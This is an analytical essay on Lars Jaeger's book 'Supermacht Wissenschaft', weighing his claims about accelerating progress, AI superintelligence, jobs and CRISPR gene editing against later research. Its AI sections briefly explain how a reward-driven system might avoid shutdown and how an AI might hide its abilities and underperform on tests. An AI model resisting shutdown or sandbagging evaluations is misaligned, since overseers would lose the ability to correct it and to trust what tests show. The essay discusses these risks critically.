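# Lars Jaeger's "Supermacht Wissenschaft" on artificial intelligence and the technological future

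## The book and its claim that the future has already begun

*Supermacht Wissenschaft* (2017), in English "Superpower Science: Our Future Between Heaven and Hell", is a German popular-science book by the physicist Lars Jaeger about the technologies he expected to reshape human life within a few decades. Gütersloher Verlagshaus published the book, which is a little over 400 pages long. Jaeger argues that science now changes the world faster than people notice, that artificial intelligence (AI) and genetic engineering are starting to change human beings themselves, and that the public should decide where this leads. This account of the book is based on its contents list, preface and pages 19 to 40, which the publisher offers as a free sample, and otherwise on Jaeger's interviews and other writings.

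Jaeger, born in Heidelberg in 1969, took a doctorate in theoretical physics and researched non-linear dynamics, the mathematics of chaotic systems, at the Max Planck Institute for the Physics of Complex Systems in Dresden. He left partly because the work had become too narrow. In *Zwischen Himmel und Hölle* (2017), an interview with Heidelberg's student newspaper ruprecht, he said that eventually only five or six people in the world cared about his topics. In 1997 he joined a quantitative research firm in Zurich, and he went on to a career in hedge funds. According to the *Personal Details* on his website, he co-founded one asset manager, spent eight years as a partner in another and founded a third. Alongside this career he wrote popular books, including a history of the natural sciences in 2014, a book on science and spirituality in 2016 and *Supermacht Wissenschaft* in 2017. He died in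 June 2024, aged 54.

### A safari bus without a driver

In the preface, Jaeger compares the three parts of the book to the stages of a safari. At first his readers sit in a safe bus and look out at the inventions of scientists and engineers as if at exotic animals. Then they notice that the animals are looking back and might eat them, and that nobody is driving the bus, which could end up in a waterhole or hit a termite mound. In the last stage the passengers take the wheel and decide together where they do and don't want to go.

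The twelve chapters loosely follow this plan. Part I opens with "Technomania", the survey of new technologies, and "Wunderwelten" (worlds of wonder), whose headings are mostly medical. But it also includes two darker chapters, one on the dangers of unguided progress, from cyberwar to climate change, and one on the "makers of humans". Part II covers surveillance and big data, quantum physics and AI (under the title "Black Box"), what Jaeger calls ethical burn-out, and virtual worlds. Part III covers intellectual honesty, the case against leaving decisions to the market, and "Big Talk", Jaeger's name for a conversation across all of society, and ends with a manifesto.

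Jaeger did not hold strictly to the image of a bus without a driver. In the ruprecht interview, he asked whether people want to leave responsibility for the future to a small elite in Silicon Valley, which suggests that the bus has the wrong driver rather than none.

### The 14 key technologies

"Technomania" contains a list of what Jaeger calls key technologies (Schlüsseltechnologien), each with a page or two of explanation:

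1. Quantum technologies, above all the quantum computer
2. Nanotechnology
3. Genetic engineering
4. Artificial intelligence
5. Industrie 4.0, the German name for factories in which networked machines and products coordinate themselves
6. Neuro-enhancement, from stimulant pills to brain implants
7. Consciousness technology, meaning virtual reality that alters how people experience themselves
8. Biosensors
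9. Stem cells
10. Life extension
11. Food technology
12. Energy technology
13. Big data
14. Synthetic life

AI comes fourth, under the subtitle "control over our lives". The order doesn't look like a ranking, since Jaeger uses his superlatives for quantum theory and the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The AI entry differs from the others by describing a feedback loop. Jaeger writes that a machine more intelligent than humans could advance science faster and build still more intelligent machines, until people can no longer keep up.

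Jaeger later moved AI to the top. In the German table of contents at the bookseller Lehmanns, it is the first of 17 technologies in *Where Is Science Leading Us?* (2024), which he wrote with Michel Dacorogna. Several headings also became more cautious. The 2017 heading described nanotechnology as "creating objects out of 'nothing'". The 2024 version adds "or only a dream?", and the heading on quantum computers changed in much the same way.

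### How Jaeger argues that the future is already here

Jaeger begins by claiming that since the 19th century, the findings of the natural sciences have altered human life more than any political, economic, social or intellectual development of the previous 10,000 years. To support this, he imagines a visitor from a hundred years ago who encounters jets, antibiotics, nuclear power, organ transplants and the internet, and takes much of it for magic. The example is vivid, but Jaeger gives no measure for comparing these developments, and his 10,000 years include all of the history of writing and most of the history of farming. Even if he is right about the size of the change, that doesn't show that change is accelerating.

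Jaeger's first argument that progress is accelerating is that many fields now advance at once and contribute to each other. In earlier centuries, he says, one discipline led at a time: mechanics up to the steam engine, then electricity, then chemistry, then atomic and quantum physics. In the ruprecht interview he counted about a dozen current technologies, each likely to shape the world as much as nuclear energy did. *Das Dilemma der modernen Wissenschaften*, an unsigned essay that is apparently his (it links to his website and repeats lines of the preface almost word for word), gives a similar list for the preceding 25 years, from cosmology and genetics to brain research and nanophysics. The interaction between fields is the most convincing part of his case because it explains how progress in one field can speed up another, for instance when an advance in computing makes gene research cheaper.

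Jaeger also writes in the preface that breakthroughs used to take decades and now arrive monthly. He supports this with a comparison from ordinary life, not a count of breakthroughs. He says 1993 was not so different from 1970, but asks what 2017 still has in common with 1993.

The two intervals Jaeger compares are almost equally long (23 and 24 years), which makes the comparison a fairer rough test than it looks. Most readers old enough to remember will probably agree with him. But his examples of how daily life has changed are smartphones, WhatsApp and Facebook, which all belong to one cluster of technologies. Laboratory science also advanced during the interval when supposedly little happened. Jaeger himself told ruprecht that genetic engineering was about 40 years old, which puts its beginnings in the 1970s, in the middle of that interval. His comparison may therefore show that discoveries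 take time to reach daily life, rather than that discovery is speeding up. Jaeger gives an example of such a delay in the preface, where he notes that the scientific foundations of today's cars and aircraft date from the 18th and 19th centuries.

He also claims that the public fails to see what is going on. He writes that hardly anyone knows that medical technology already lets paraplegics walk again, that people steer robots by thought alone, that researchers have linked animal brains so that they act as one, or that 3D printers produce meat and working organs. His eleven examples are at very different stages of development. Some are animal experiments, one is a translation device in first trials, and others sound like finished products. People may have overlooked some of them because they had not left the laboratory. Jaeger was more relaxed about public ignorance in conversation than in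 print. He told ruprecht that people have used technology they don't understand for over 150 years, and that nobody needs to know the details of quantum physics. He wanted them to understand broadly how such a theory has affected their lives and might still do so.

From all this Jaeger concludes that people are already in the middle of the future, and only their lack of awareness separates them from it. Taken literally, that can't be right, because a result in mice or a prototype can fail, stall or stay too expensive, and awareness won't then bring it into anyone's life. Jaeger half concedes the point in a footnote. He writes that the horizon for his expectations is nearer 20 than 50 years, so he should live to see whether they come true, because it is too easy to make predictions one can no longer be held to account for. The footnote is unusually honest for a book of this kind. It turns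 a slogan into a forecast for roughly 2037, and Jaeger lived through the first seven years of the forecast period.

The preface takes its picture of the future from the physicist Michio Kaku, who expects perfected bodies and perhaps unlimited lifespans by 2100, but Jaeger calls Kaku's theses contested. In *Das Dilemma der modernen Wissenschaften*, Jaeger says he is sceptical of them but holds that science has already gone some way towards making them real.

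### Is progress speeding up?

Jaeger's central sentence is that the most dramatic thing about the changes is their growing speed. Economists have a way of examining this that keeps speed apart from effort. In many models of long-run growth,

growth rate = effective number of researchers × research productivity,

where research productivity is the growth that each researcher yields. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, looked at both factors across industries, products and firms. Research effort was rising substantially and productivity was falling sharply, everywhere they looked. Their prime example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips. To keep the doubling going now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

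This does not mean that progress in chips has slowed down. If 18 times as many people each achieve an eighteenth as much, the growth rate stays the same. But that rate is not accelerating, even though it takes more and more people to maintain, and chips underlie the smartphones, big data and AI on which much of Jaeger's case depends. If progress in chips has not accelerated in percentage terms, it is hard to see why we should assume that it has elsewhere.

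Jaeger's obvious response would be to dispute the measure. A short comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* grants that ideas are getting harder to find on the specification that Bloom and colleagues adopt, but questions why that should be the benchmark. It is hardly a rebuttal, since it runs only a few lines and its writer ends by wanting to think about it more. But the choice of measure matters a good deal, because each doubling adds as many transistors as the chip already had. Counted in transistors rather than percentages, a researcher today adds vastly more than one did in 1970, and progress has accelerated enormously. Jaeger never specifies which count he means. The comment also makes a point against him, that innovations now have less effect on people's well-being because people are so much richer. Adding more transistors each year therefore need not change people's lives more.

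A second body of research looks at papers and patents. In 2023 Michael Park and colleagues reported in *Nature* that both had become less "disruptive" over the decades. Their measure, the CD index, depends on how later authors cite a work. Take all later works that cite a given paper or any of the papers in its reference list. Let A be the number that cite the paper alone, B the number that cite it together with its references, and C the number that cite only the references. Then

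CD = (A − B) / (A + B + C).

A score of 1 means that the paper has made its predecessors dispensable, and a score of −1 means that everyone who cites it also cites them. Park and colleagues computed the index for almost 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents and found that the average score was falling.

The score is unreliable for papers without references. For these, B and C are zero by definition, so a single citation gives the maximum score of 1. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) attributes the whole reported decline to them. In the databases examined, 97% of the papers and 78% of the patents with the maximum score list no references, although most of the original documents do have some. These gaps in the data become rarer over time, which lowers the average score whether or not science has changed. The critics argue that Park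 and colleagues missed this because a plotting mistake left these entries out of their charts but not out of the calculation.

That objection is serious, but it may go too far. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) includes a regression with a separate term for works that cite nothing, which directly allows for the jump in the score. For papers, the yearly coefficients are close to zero in the late 1940s and reliably negative from 1965, reaching −0.0128 in 1969. So a decline remains after the correction, but in those years it is small compared with the effect of having no references, whose coefficient of 0.69 is more than fifty times as large. Because the measure is so sensitive to missing data, the safest reading is that the average paper has probably become somewhat less disruptive, but the exact amount deserves little weight.

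A falling average also doesn't contradict Jaeger outright. If the number of papers grows quickly enough, the number of disruptive ones can rise while their share shrinks, and the number would matter for his monthly breakthroughs. The evidence on chips is a bigger problem for him because the researchers measured output directly instead of relying on citations.

Both bodies of research describe science done by people. The papers that Park and colleagues studied end in 2010, and Bloom and colleagues published in 2020, before AI systems took on part of the work of research. In the growth equation, such systems would count either as additional researchers or as an increase in what each human researcher gets done. Either could offset the falling productivity that Bloom and colleagues found, and programs can be copied much faster than physicists can be trained. This is the feedback loop from Jaeger's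 entry on AI, and it is a better reason to expect acceleration than his comparison of 1970, 1993 and 2017. But in 2017 he could offer it only as a prediction, so it supports his claim that change will speed up more than his claim that the future had already begun.

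## Artificial intelligence, automation and superintelligence

The feedback loop is the climax of a very short argument. On pages 31 to 33, Jaeger gets from a board game to the loss of human control in five steps:

1. In 1997 a computer beat the world chess champion by calculating, but in 2016 another beat a Go champion by learning.
2. Deep learning, the method behind the 2016 win, will let one machine do many things instead of the single task its engineers had in mind.
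3. Research is therefore approaching human intelligence and may go beyond it.
4. A machine that surpasses people, a "superintelligence", would set off the feedback loop.
5. People would be left behind, and the machine would take control of their lives and their future.

Jaeger's evidence gets weaker as the argument goes on. He supports the beginning with two famous matches, but the end with only a quotation from 1993 and the opinion of "some scientists", whom he doesn't name.

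### Calculation and learning

The chess computer, IBM's Deep Blue, defeated Garry Kasparov by brute force. It evaluated about 200 million possible moves a second, according to Deutsche Telekom's *Now that it can play Go, can we let AI go play?*. Brute force is much harder to apply to Go, because a player has around 250 possible moves at each turn, compared with around 35 in chess. At 200 million moves a second, a machine could go through every sequence of six moves in chess in about nine seconds, but would need two weeks to do the same in Go.

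AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, got around this with deep learning, in which engineers train a many-layered artificial neural network on examples. The network receives a position and predicts a move. When the prediction is wrong, the training procedure slightly changes the numbers that connect the layers, making a better prediction more likely next time. AlphaGo's developers first trained it on 30 million moves by human players, then had it play against itself. In March 2016 it defeated Lee Sedol, whom Jaeger calls the world champion. Scientific American ranks Ke Jie first, but AlphaGo beat him too, in May 2017, a month before Jaeger signed his preface.

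Jaeger contrasts the stubborn calculation of chess with the intuition and creativity of Go. In his article on the match, *One seemingly small step for mankind, one giant leap for artificial intelligence*, he went further and wrote that some of AlphaGo's moves took effect only 50 moves later and so couldn't come from pure computing power. This contrast is too neat, because learning made calculation feasible in Go but did not replace it. Colyer (2017), in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, cites the paper on the earlier AlphaGo, which has "deep neural networks and tree search" in its title. DeepMind (2017) also describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero, as a neural network combined with "a powerful search algorithm". The network picks out promising moves and estimates who is winning, and the search calculates how those moves would play out.

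### Did winning at Go show breadth?

Jaeger next claims that deep learning increases machine intelligence "in breadth". AlphaGo is a strange example, since it could only play Go. The World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* (2017) calls the game "tightly constrained". Unlike most human work, Go has rules that never change, a board both players can see in full and a result nobody can dispute, and it lets a program play millions of practice games at no risk to anyone.

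AlphaGo suggested that its method could work for other tasks, even though the program itself could only play Go. AlphaGo Zero made this clearer a few months after the book came out. It started with only the rules and beat its predecessor 100–0. Jaeger later noted in *Worries about Artificial Intelligence* that this took only three days and 4.9 million games, and that the approach had similar success in chess. But using the same method to train a Go program and then a chess program does not yet produce one program that can play both, let alone write a letter.

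Still, Jaeger turned out to be right about breadth, and sooner than many people expected. The breakthrough came through language rather than games, when engineers trained networks on huge amounts of text and a single model could then translate, program, summarise and do mathematics. This is the best forecast in his three pages, but it went further than his evidence supported. A year before making it, in the 2016 article, he had only asked whether deep learning might finally lead to "strong" AI, which solves problems creatively as people do, and had admitted that research on strong AI had so far failed to deliver.

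Whether machines have reached human intelligence depends on the ability. The best language models outperform almost everyone at some difficult intellectual work, such as competition mathematics, but still make mistakes on questions that people find easy. They don't meet the usual definition of superintelligence, which requires an AI to surpass humans in practically all intellectual tasks.

### Does the feedback loop run away?

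The part of the loop in which AI advances science has plainly begun, for instance with programs that predict the shapes of proteins. This doesn't mean that progress will outpace people, because that depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next.

Suppose that the first improvement adds 10 points on some scale of ability and that each later one is r times as large as the one before. If r is 1.5, the gains grow without limit. If r is 0.5, they come to 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, which never exceeds 20:

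total gain = 10 / (1 − r), for r below 1.

Both cases are feedback loops in which better machines build better machines, but only one leads to the explosion Jaeger describes, and he doesn't discuss the difference. Falling research productivity in chips is a reason to think r may be low, but the ease of copying AI researchers is a reason to think progress could be very fast even if it is. A loop that levels off could also do so far above human ability, so the levelling off would offer little reassurance.

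### The missing premise

Jaeger doesn't explain on pages 31 to 33 why a machine more intelligent than people would also take control of them. Such a machine could also serve people very well.

Mannino, Althaus and colleagues gave the usual explanation in German in *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2015), two years before Jaeger's book. They argue that an AI could in principle have any goal, and that human, ethically shaped goals are a tiny subset of the possible ones. They expect that by the end of the century AI will probably be as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above chimpanzees. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, on whom Jaeger relies for his idea of intellectual honesty, co-wrote the paper. Jaeger's preface has a similar image, in which a bodiless network intelligence rules the earth of the 22nd century and ordinary people have as few rights as apes do today. But he presents it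 as a scenario and doesn't include the argument about goals.

That argument is also incomplete, because engineers don't choose goals at random from all possible ones. The small size of the human subset matters little if engineers can reliably hit it. Nautilus' *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* gives a more concrete reason to doubt that they can. In reinforcement learning, a system receives reward for certain acts or outcomes and gets better at steering its surroundings towards high reward. If the reward captures only part of what people want, a more capable system may pursue that part at the expense of the rest. Because switching the system off would end the reward, avoiding shutdown can also become a means to almost any goal.

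The most extreme version of this reasoning is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect a sufficiently powerful AI to destroy humanity. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) dismisses their theses as speculative. They are speculative, since nobody has built such a system, but it is just as speculative to assume that a superintelligence would respect human interests, and being wrong about that would be much worse.

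Jaeger may not need the premise if he means only that people will lose control. That could happen without any hostility towards them, if they came to depend on decisions they can no longer follow or check. The headings of chapter 6 fit this reading. They include "Blind trust", "Out of control" and "The intellectual overload of humans", and none refers to a machine's goals. The chapter's subtitle names a "final stop", the technological singularity, which is the supposed point at which machines improve themselves so fast that people can no longer follow or predict events. This, too, involves incomprehension rather than hostility. But if Jaeger means that the human era itself will end, he does need a reason why the machine would act against people, and the headings don't indicate that he gives one.

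### Vinge's forecast for 2023

To show how close all this is, Jaeger quotes the mathematician and computer pioneer Vernor Vinge, who predicted in 1993 that within 30 years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence. Jaeger puts the date at 2023 and says we are well on the way to fulfilling the prediction. He adds that we should worry about Vinge's next prediction, that the human era will end shortly afterwards.

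The date is more exact than Vinge intended. In the same essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, a 25-year range that has not yet ended.

Vinge forecast only that the means to create a superintelligence would exist by 2023. A forecast that a superintelligence itself would exist by then would have been wrong, but his is harder to refute. If somebody builds one in 2029 by enlarging and refining the kind of language model that existed in 2023, Vinge's defenders could say that the means had existed on time. A forecast that people can only score years after its deadline is not much use as a warning. Jaeger insists in his footnote that forecasters should be accountable, but he overlooks this problem.

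The experts Jaeger could have cited in 2017 were less specific. According to Mannino and colleagues, many of them thought it plausible that AI far superior to humans in every field would arrive this century. That view is as compatible with 2090 as with Vinge's dates, so it does not support the claim that people were well on the way to meeting a 2023 deadline.

Jaeger's superintelligence scenario is no longer just the opinion of some scientists, as it was in 2017. An AI researcher with three decades of experience writes in Asia Times that the leading companies, backed by hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, now openly aim to create superintelligence. This doesn't show that they will succeed.

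### Black boxes and decisions over life and death

Some of the dangers that interest Jaeger don't require a superintelligence. One comes from black boxes, systems whose results people can use although nobody can fully explain how the systems reach them. Deep learning produces black boxes almost by design. AlphaGo's rules for choosing a move lie somewhere in a vast collection of numbers adjusted during training, and no programmer writes them down.

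When ruprecht asked Jaeger whether it was dangerous to use technology that one doesn't understand, he asked in return who understands every detail of how a railway works. That is a good answer for quantum physics but a poor one for AI, because railway engineers understand the system even if passengers don't, and can find out why a brake failed. With a neural network, even the engineers may not know why something went wrong. Jaeger acknowledged this problem a year later, when he wrote that modern technologies produce results that experts no longer fully comprehend.

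Systems can also become opaque when they interact. Mannino and colleagues describe the American stock market crash of 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to the market in unforeseen ways and some important shares lost more than 90% of their value within minutes before recovering. They point out that the damage from a similar failure in military systems might not be reversible. They also recommend four principles from Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom: an AI should be understandable, predictable in principle and hard to manipulate, and it should be clear who is responsible for an accident. The paper adds that experts must have enough time to react and veto, a useful condition because an explanation is of limited help after a crash.

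The first of these principles is hard to satisfy with deep learning. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside neural networks but can't yet fully explain a large model, so the title "Black Box" still fits.

Chapter 3 has a section called "Death by Algorithm". Jaeger gave an example of what this might mean in an earlier article on AlphaGo. He wrote that the US National Security Agency had scored tens of millions of people in Pakistan on how likely they were to be planning a terrorist attack, and that 2,500 to 4,000 people had died on the basis of these data, apparently including Osama bin Laden. He cites nothing to connect the scores to the deaths, and bin Laden is an odd case to include because American commandos killed him after years of searching for him in particular.

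The worry doesn't depend on his numbers, though. Imagine a system that scores 50 million people, of whom 5,000 are planning attacks. It finds all 5,000 but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest, or about 50,000 people. Ten out of every eleven people it flags are therefore innocent. Understanding the network better wouldn't change this, because attackers are so rare. Only a person with other evidence can tell the two groups apart, and it's hard to see who would have time to do that for 55,000 people.

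### Industrie 4.0 and jobs

Jaeger is more cheerful about Industrie 4.0. The name implies three earlier industrial revolutions, which he dates to about 1800 (machines), the late 19th century (assembly lines) and about 1970 (computers). In the fourth, machines are supposed to coordinate with each other without people or a central computer. A workpiece might send instructions to the next machine, and a car buyer can choose from tens of thousands of variants. Jaeger also gives playful examples of household objects, such as an umbrella that blinks when rain is coming and a fork that beeps when its owner eats too fast.

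Jaeger's best example undermines his definition. Tesla's engineers saw from their cars' sensor data that Swiss customers had trouble with hill starts in snow, so they wrote new software and sent it overnight to every Tesla. The next morning drivers had an extra button. This is impressive, but it is the opposite of machines organising themselves, because a company collected everyone's data in one place and its staff decided what all the cars would do.

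Jaeger says little about work beyond predicting that some occupations will appear and others will vanish completely, and he refers readers to chapters 3 and 5. His discussion in chapter 3 is headed "Rich and poor – a board member made of zeros and ones", which suggests that he expected automation to reach the boardroom as well as the factory, and to divide people by income. Economists were making similar predictions at the time. Mannino and colleagues cite forecasts of falling wages and much higher unemployment, and a 2013 analysis that found 47% of American jobs very likely to be automatable within 10 to 20 years. That figure estimates how many jobs machines could do, not how many people would lose their jobs. Work that needs social intelligence, creativity or dexterity was supposed to be safest, but models that produce text and pictures have since made creative work look much less safe.

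The first large studies of generative AI's effect on employment have produced conflicting results. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. After allowing for shocks to individual firms, they found a 13% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. They found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

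These results can both be true, because a firm can stop hiring beginners without changing the pay or hours of the people it already employs. If this is happening, Jaeger's division between rich and poor may at first be one between people who already have a career and people trying to start one. But in the American payroll study, the effect of AI is hard to separate from everything else that happened to young software developers after 2022. Neither study is evidence of mass unemployment, but because both describe AI as people used it up to 2025, they can't rule it out for the much more capable systems of 2026.

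### How Jaeger later restated the danger

In 2018 Jaeger reviewed a thriller by the German novelist Frank Schätzing in which an AI becomes a superintelligence. In *The Tyranny of the Butterfly*, Jaeger calls the plot far-fetched and objects, as a physicist, to its travel between parallel universes, because quantum theory rules out any causal connection between them. But he takes the AI seriously, and highlights that it produces results nobody can follow and eventually hides its abilities from its creators for strategic reasons.

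This adds an important possibility to the 2017 argument, in which people lose control because the machine is too fast for them. They might also not notice that they are losing it. If developers judge a system by testing it, one that deliberately does badly will seem safer than it is, and repeating the tests won't help. They would have to look inside the system, which is hard to do with a black box. Jaeger again gives no reason why the AI would do this, but a system with goals of its own would have reason to hide its abilities if revealing them led people to restrict it.

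Jaeger ends the review by welcoming anything that makes people aware of scientific and technological progress. That is generous to Schätzing, but it doesn't fit well with Jaeger's own call for intellectual honesty, because a frightening story can also lead people to believe things that aren't true.

His last major statement on AI is more guarded. *Where Is Science Leading Us?* appeared in English in 2023. The German contents list mentioned earlier matches it almost chapter for chapter, so it evidently belongs to a German edition of the same book. The heading on AI changed from a statement about control over our lives to a question about whether AI was "improving or controlling our lives". A later heading is a question about whether the interaction of AI and the brain would eventually lead to superhuman intelligence. In their introduction, Jaeger and Dacorogna list superintelligences among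 the risks that could wipe out humanity, along with nuclear bombs and engineered pandemics. But their examples of the main problems of the present and near future are climate change, data protection, genetic change and virtual reality, not superintelligence. They dated the introduction June 2023, and by Jaeger's reckoning Vinge's forecast was due that year.

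## Genetic engineering and the changing of humans

Genetic change, one of the nearer problems that Jaeger and Dacorogna listed in 2023, was already central to the 2017 book. It most clearly illustrates the idea that connects the 14 key technologies. Jaeger told ruprecht that people had used technology to change nature for 200 to 300 years and were now starting to change human beings. He called this an epochal step, wording he said he had borrowed from the philosopher Karl Jaspers, who used it for the period from 800 to 200 BC, when, among other things, monotheistic religions emerged.

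People have been changing nature for thousands of years, and the Max Planck Society counts the domestication of animals and plants as an early way of changing genomes. People also changed themselves long before 2017, with vaccines, glasses and schools. Researchers can now rewrite the instructions from which a body develops and, if they do this in an embryo, pass the change on to later generations. Because this ability is new, Jaeger's claim is strongest for embryos and much weaker for the pills and headsets he also includes.

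### The shotgun and the precision rifle

In *Eradication of entire species*, Jaeger describes CRISPR/Cas9 as a Lego-brick finder and a pair of scissors in one. The finder is a strand of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, that researchers design to match their target. The scissors are Cas9, a bacterial protein. According to the research magazine Forschung Frankfurt (2018), researchers link the matching strand to a docking piece and attach this "guide RNA" to Cas9. The guide binds to the matching DNA, and Cas9 cuts it. The cell then repairs the break. If it only rejoins the ends, it often loses or adds a few letters of DNA, which can disable the gene. If the researchers supply a template, the cell may copy it into the gap.

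A guide usually matches 20 letters of DNA. DNA has four letters, so there are 4²⁰ possible guides, or about 1.1 trillion, while the human genome is only about three billion letters long. A second exact match is therefore unlikely. But Cas9 sometimes cuts in the wrong place, where the match is imperfect. If it can cut with up to three wrong letters, the same guide could lead it to cut any of more than 30,000 different sequences.

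Jaeger told ruprecht that geneticists used to fire at DNA with a shotgun and now have a precision rifle. Early methods did insert genes at more or less random places, but targeted tools existed before CRISPR. The Max Planck Society lists two targeted tools besides CRISPR, zinc-finger nucleases and TALENs. Both recognise DNA with proteins that researchers have to redesign for each target, whereas CRISPR needs only a new piece of RNA. According to Heidelberg's Marsilius-Kolleg, changes that once took months and large resources now take days. CRISPR therefore mainly made targeted editing cheaper and easier rather than more precise. This supports Jaeger's other claim in the interview, that CRISPR could democratise genetic engineering and reach even school laboratories.

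### Layla's treatment

Jaeger begins his entry on genetic engineering with Layla, a baby whom London doctors treated for an aggressive leukaemia in 2015. He then introduces CRISPR, a technique discovered three years earlier that makes such interventions much easier. The doctors used TALENs, according to Great Ormond Street Hospital's *World first use of gene-edited immune cells to treat ‘incurable’ leukaemia* (2015). Jaeger never explicitly writes that they used CRISPR, but most readers will assume so. He also gives Layla's age as 14 weeks, which was her age at diagnosis; she was about a year old when she received the gene-edited cells.

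The cells came from a healthy donor. The doctors added a gene that made them target the leukaemia, then used TALENs to disable two of the cells' own genes. One cut stopped the donor cells from attacking the patient's body, and the other let them survive a drug that suppressed her own immune system.

Jaeger called the result a cure, although the hospital warned at the time that it had treated only one child. He seems to have been right about Layla. Guardo, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term outcomes of genome-edited “universal” CAR19 T cells*, followed 15 children the hospital treated between 2015 and 2022. The first two infants were alive and well, but only six of the 15 children were in lasting remission, and the other nine had died. Four of the eight children who received TALEN-edited cells survived, compared with two of the seven who received CRISPR-edited cells. The numbers are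 far too small to rank the tools, but they don't support the idea that CRISPR saved these children.

### Patients and descendants

Layla can't pass her edited cells on to any children. They worked for a few weeks before she received a bone marrow transplant. Jaeger has nothing but praise for treatments like this, which change only a patient's body cells. His moral threshold is germline editing, which changes eggs, sperm or embryos, because it also manipulates "all" descendants.

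That is a slight exaggeration. If doctors edit both copies of a gene in an embryo, each of that person's children will inherit one edited copy. But if the children have partners without the edit, each grandchild has only a 50% chance of inheriting it. The exception is a gene drive, which Jaeger explains in his article on eradicating species. It contains its own CRISPR system and copies itself onto the partner's chromosome, raising the chance of inheritance from about 50% towards 100%. In 2018 a team in London used one to wipe out a caged mosquito population within a few generations. Jaeger found the thought of using it on humans eerie, but human generations are so long that a drive would take centuries to spread.

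Treatments of body cells have advanced roughly as Jaeger hoped, though more slowly. He expected CRISPR to cure AIDS, treat inherited diseases and protect people against cancer and diabetes. In 2023 regulators approved the first CRISPR therapy, for blood diseases, although Horchler and von Stechow (2023) note in *We are doomed we are saved #17* that such treatments are expensive. Penn Today reports that a baby boy has since become the first patient to receive a CRISPR therapy designed for him alone. These therapies are successes against inherited diseases, but CRISPR has not provided a cure for AIDS or protection against cancer. Jaeger also called CRISPR the most important medical breakthrough of the century, although 83 years of the century remained. He limited the claim to bioengineering in the title of his 2020 post on the Nobel Prize.

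### Can parents choose a child's intelligence?

On page 23, Jaeger writes that CRISPR and similar methods are already being used to manipulate the eye colour, height or intelligence of animals. He gives no source, and seven pages later he says that genetic engineering in animals and humans is only beginning. He is more careful in *Superpower Science* (Jaeger, 2017), an English essay promoting the book, where he says only that CRISPR "can potentially" do this. Researchers at Princeton had made mice learn faster in 1999 by adding extra copies of one gene, so the claim isn't absurd. But that was long before CRISPR, and a better score on a memory test doesn't show that breeders can set an animal's intelligence at will.

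Jaeger then predicts that parents will be able to combine eye colour, height, intelligence and strength as they like. Eye colour is the easy part, because a few genes account for most of the differences. For intelligence, the 2019 review *Genes, Cells and Brain Areas of Intelligence* reports 206 places in the genome and 1,041 genes, and even the strongest variants generally explain less than 0.1% of the differences between people. A standard formula shows how little that is:

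share of variance = 2p(1 − p)a²,

where p is how common the variant is and a is the effect of one copy, in standard deviations. If half of all copies in the population are of this variant and it explains 0.1% of the variance, a is about 0.045. On an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 15, that is about two-thirds of a point.

Many tiny effects can add up, so this doesn't make Jaeger's prediction impossible. Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025), in *Heritable polygenic editing*, put the typical effect of a common height variant at about a millimetre or less. Adding five centimetres would therefore take at least 50 changes. They consider editing on this scale unfeasible at present, but think that changing tens or hundreds of variants might become technically possible in about 30 years. That would be around 2055, whereas Jaeger's footnote implies a date of roughly 2037.

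Even then, parents could not choose freely. Researchers know very few of the variants that cause these differences, as opposed to lying near the ones that do, and most variants affect several traits at once. An edit that raises one ability may harm something else, and many edits together might leave an embryo unable to survive.

Preventing disease looks more promising. Visscher and colleagues calculate that ten edits could reduce the lifetime risk of type 2 diabetes from 10% to 0.2% among people with edited genomes. This assumes that all ten variants cause the disease. For coronary heart disease, misidentifying the two most important variants would shrink the predicted reduction in risk from 32-fold to less than tenfold.

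### From the first edited babies to the start-ups

In November 2018, 15 months after Jaeger's book came out, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, twin girls named Lulu and Nana. Ganz writes in *Enhancing Children* that He Jiankui had changed the receptor to which HIV normally attaches. Jaeger titled his post about the news "It finally happened (probably)". The Chinese authorities confirmed the edits and a further pregnancy, and He Jiankui went to prison. Gen-ethisches Netzwerk, a German group critical of genetic engineering, reports that he had broken a 2003 guideline against implanting edited embryos.

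He Jiankui was trying to prevent an infection rather than to choose talents, so Lulu and Nana were not designer babies in Jaeger's sense. But the case supports Jaeger's fear that a technology may develop faster than the rules for it. A gene-editing summit opened in Hong Kong just after the announcement, and MIT Technology Review noted that its leaders did not call for a moratorium.

The dispute is now partly about companies. In 2025 the American firm Preventive raised $30 million for embryo editing. MIT Technology Review, as quoted by the German medical site DocCheck, called this the largest known investment in the field. Preventive's chief executive says the firm works for the public good and wants to find out openly and cautiously whether embryos can be edited safely. Stein (2026) reports in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that Cathy Tie's Origin Genomics in New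 York is testing its technology on cells and hopes to prove that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks.

Most couples at risk of passing on a disease caused by a single gene can have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Editing an embryo offers them something more only if none of their embryos is healthy. Kurlemann (2021), in *Designerbabys aus dem Labor*, gives the example of the researcher Denis Rebrikov, who wanted to repair a deafness gene for couples hoping for a child who could hear. There are few such couples, and nobody can know whether an edit is safe over a lifetime until someone has lived a full life with it. Companies will probably want to offer edits against common diseases eventually, too. These would have far more customers, but the science is much less certain.

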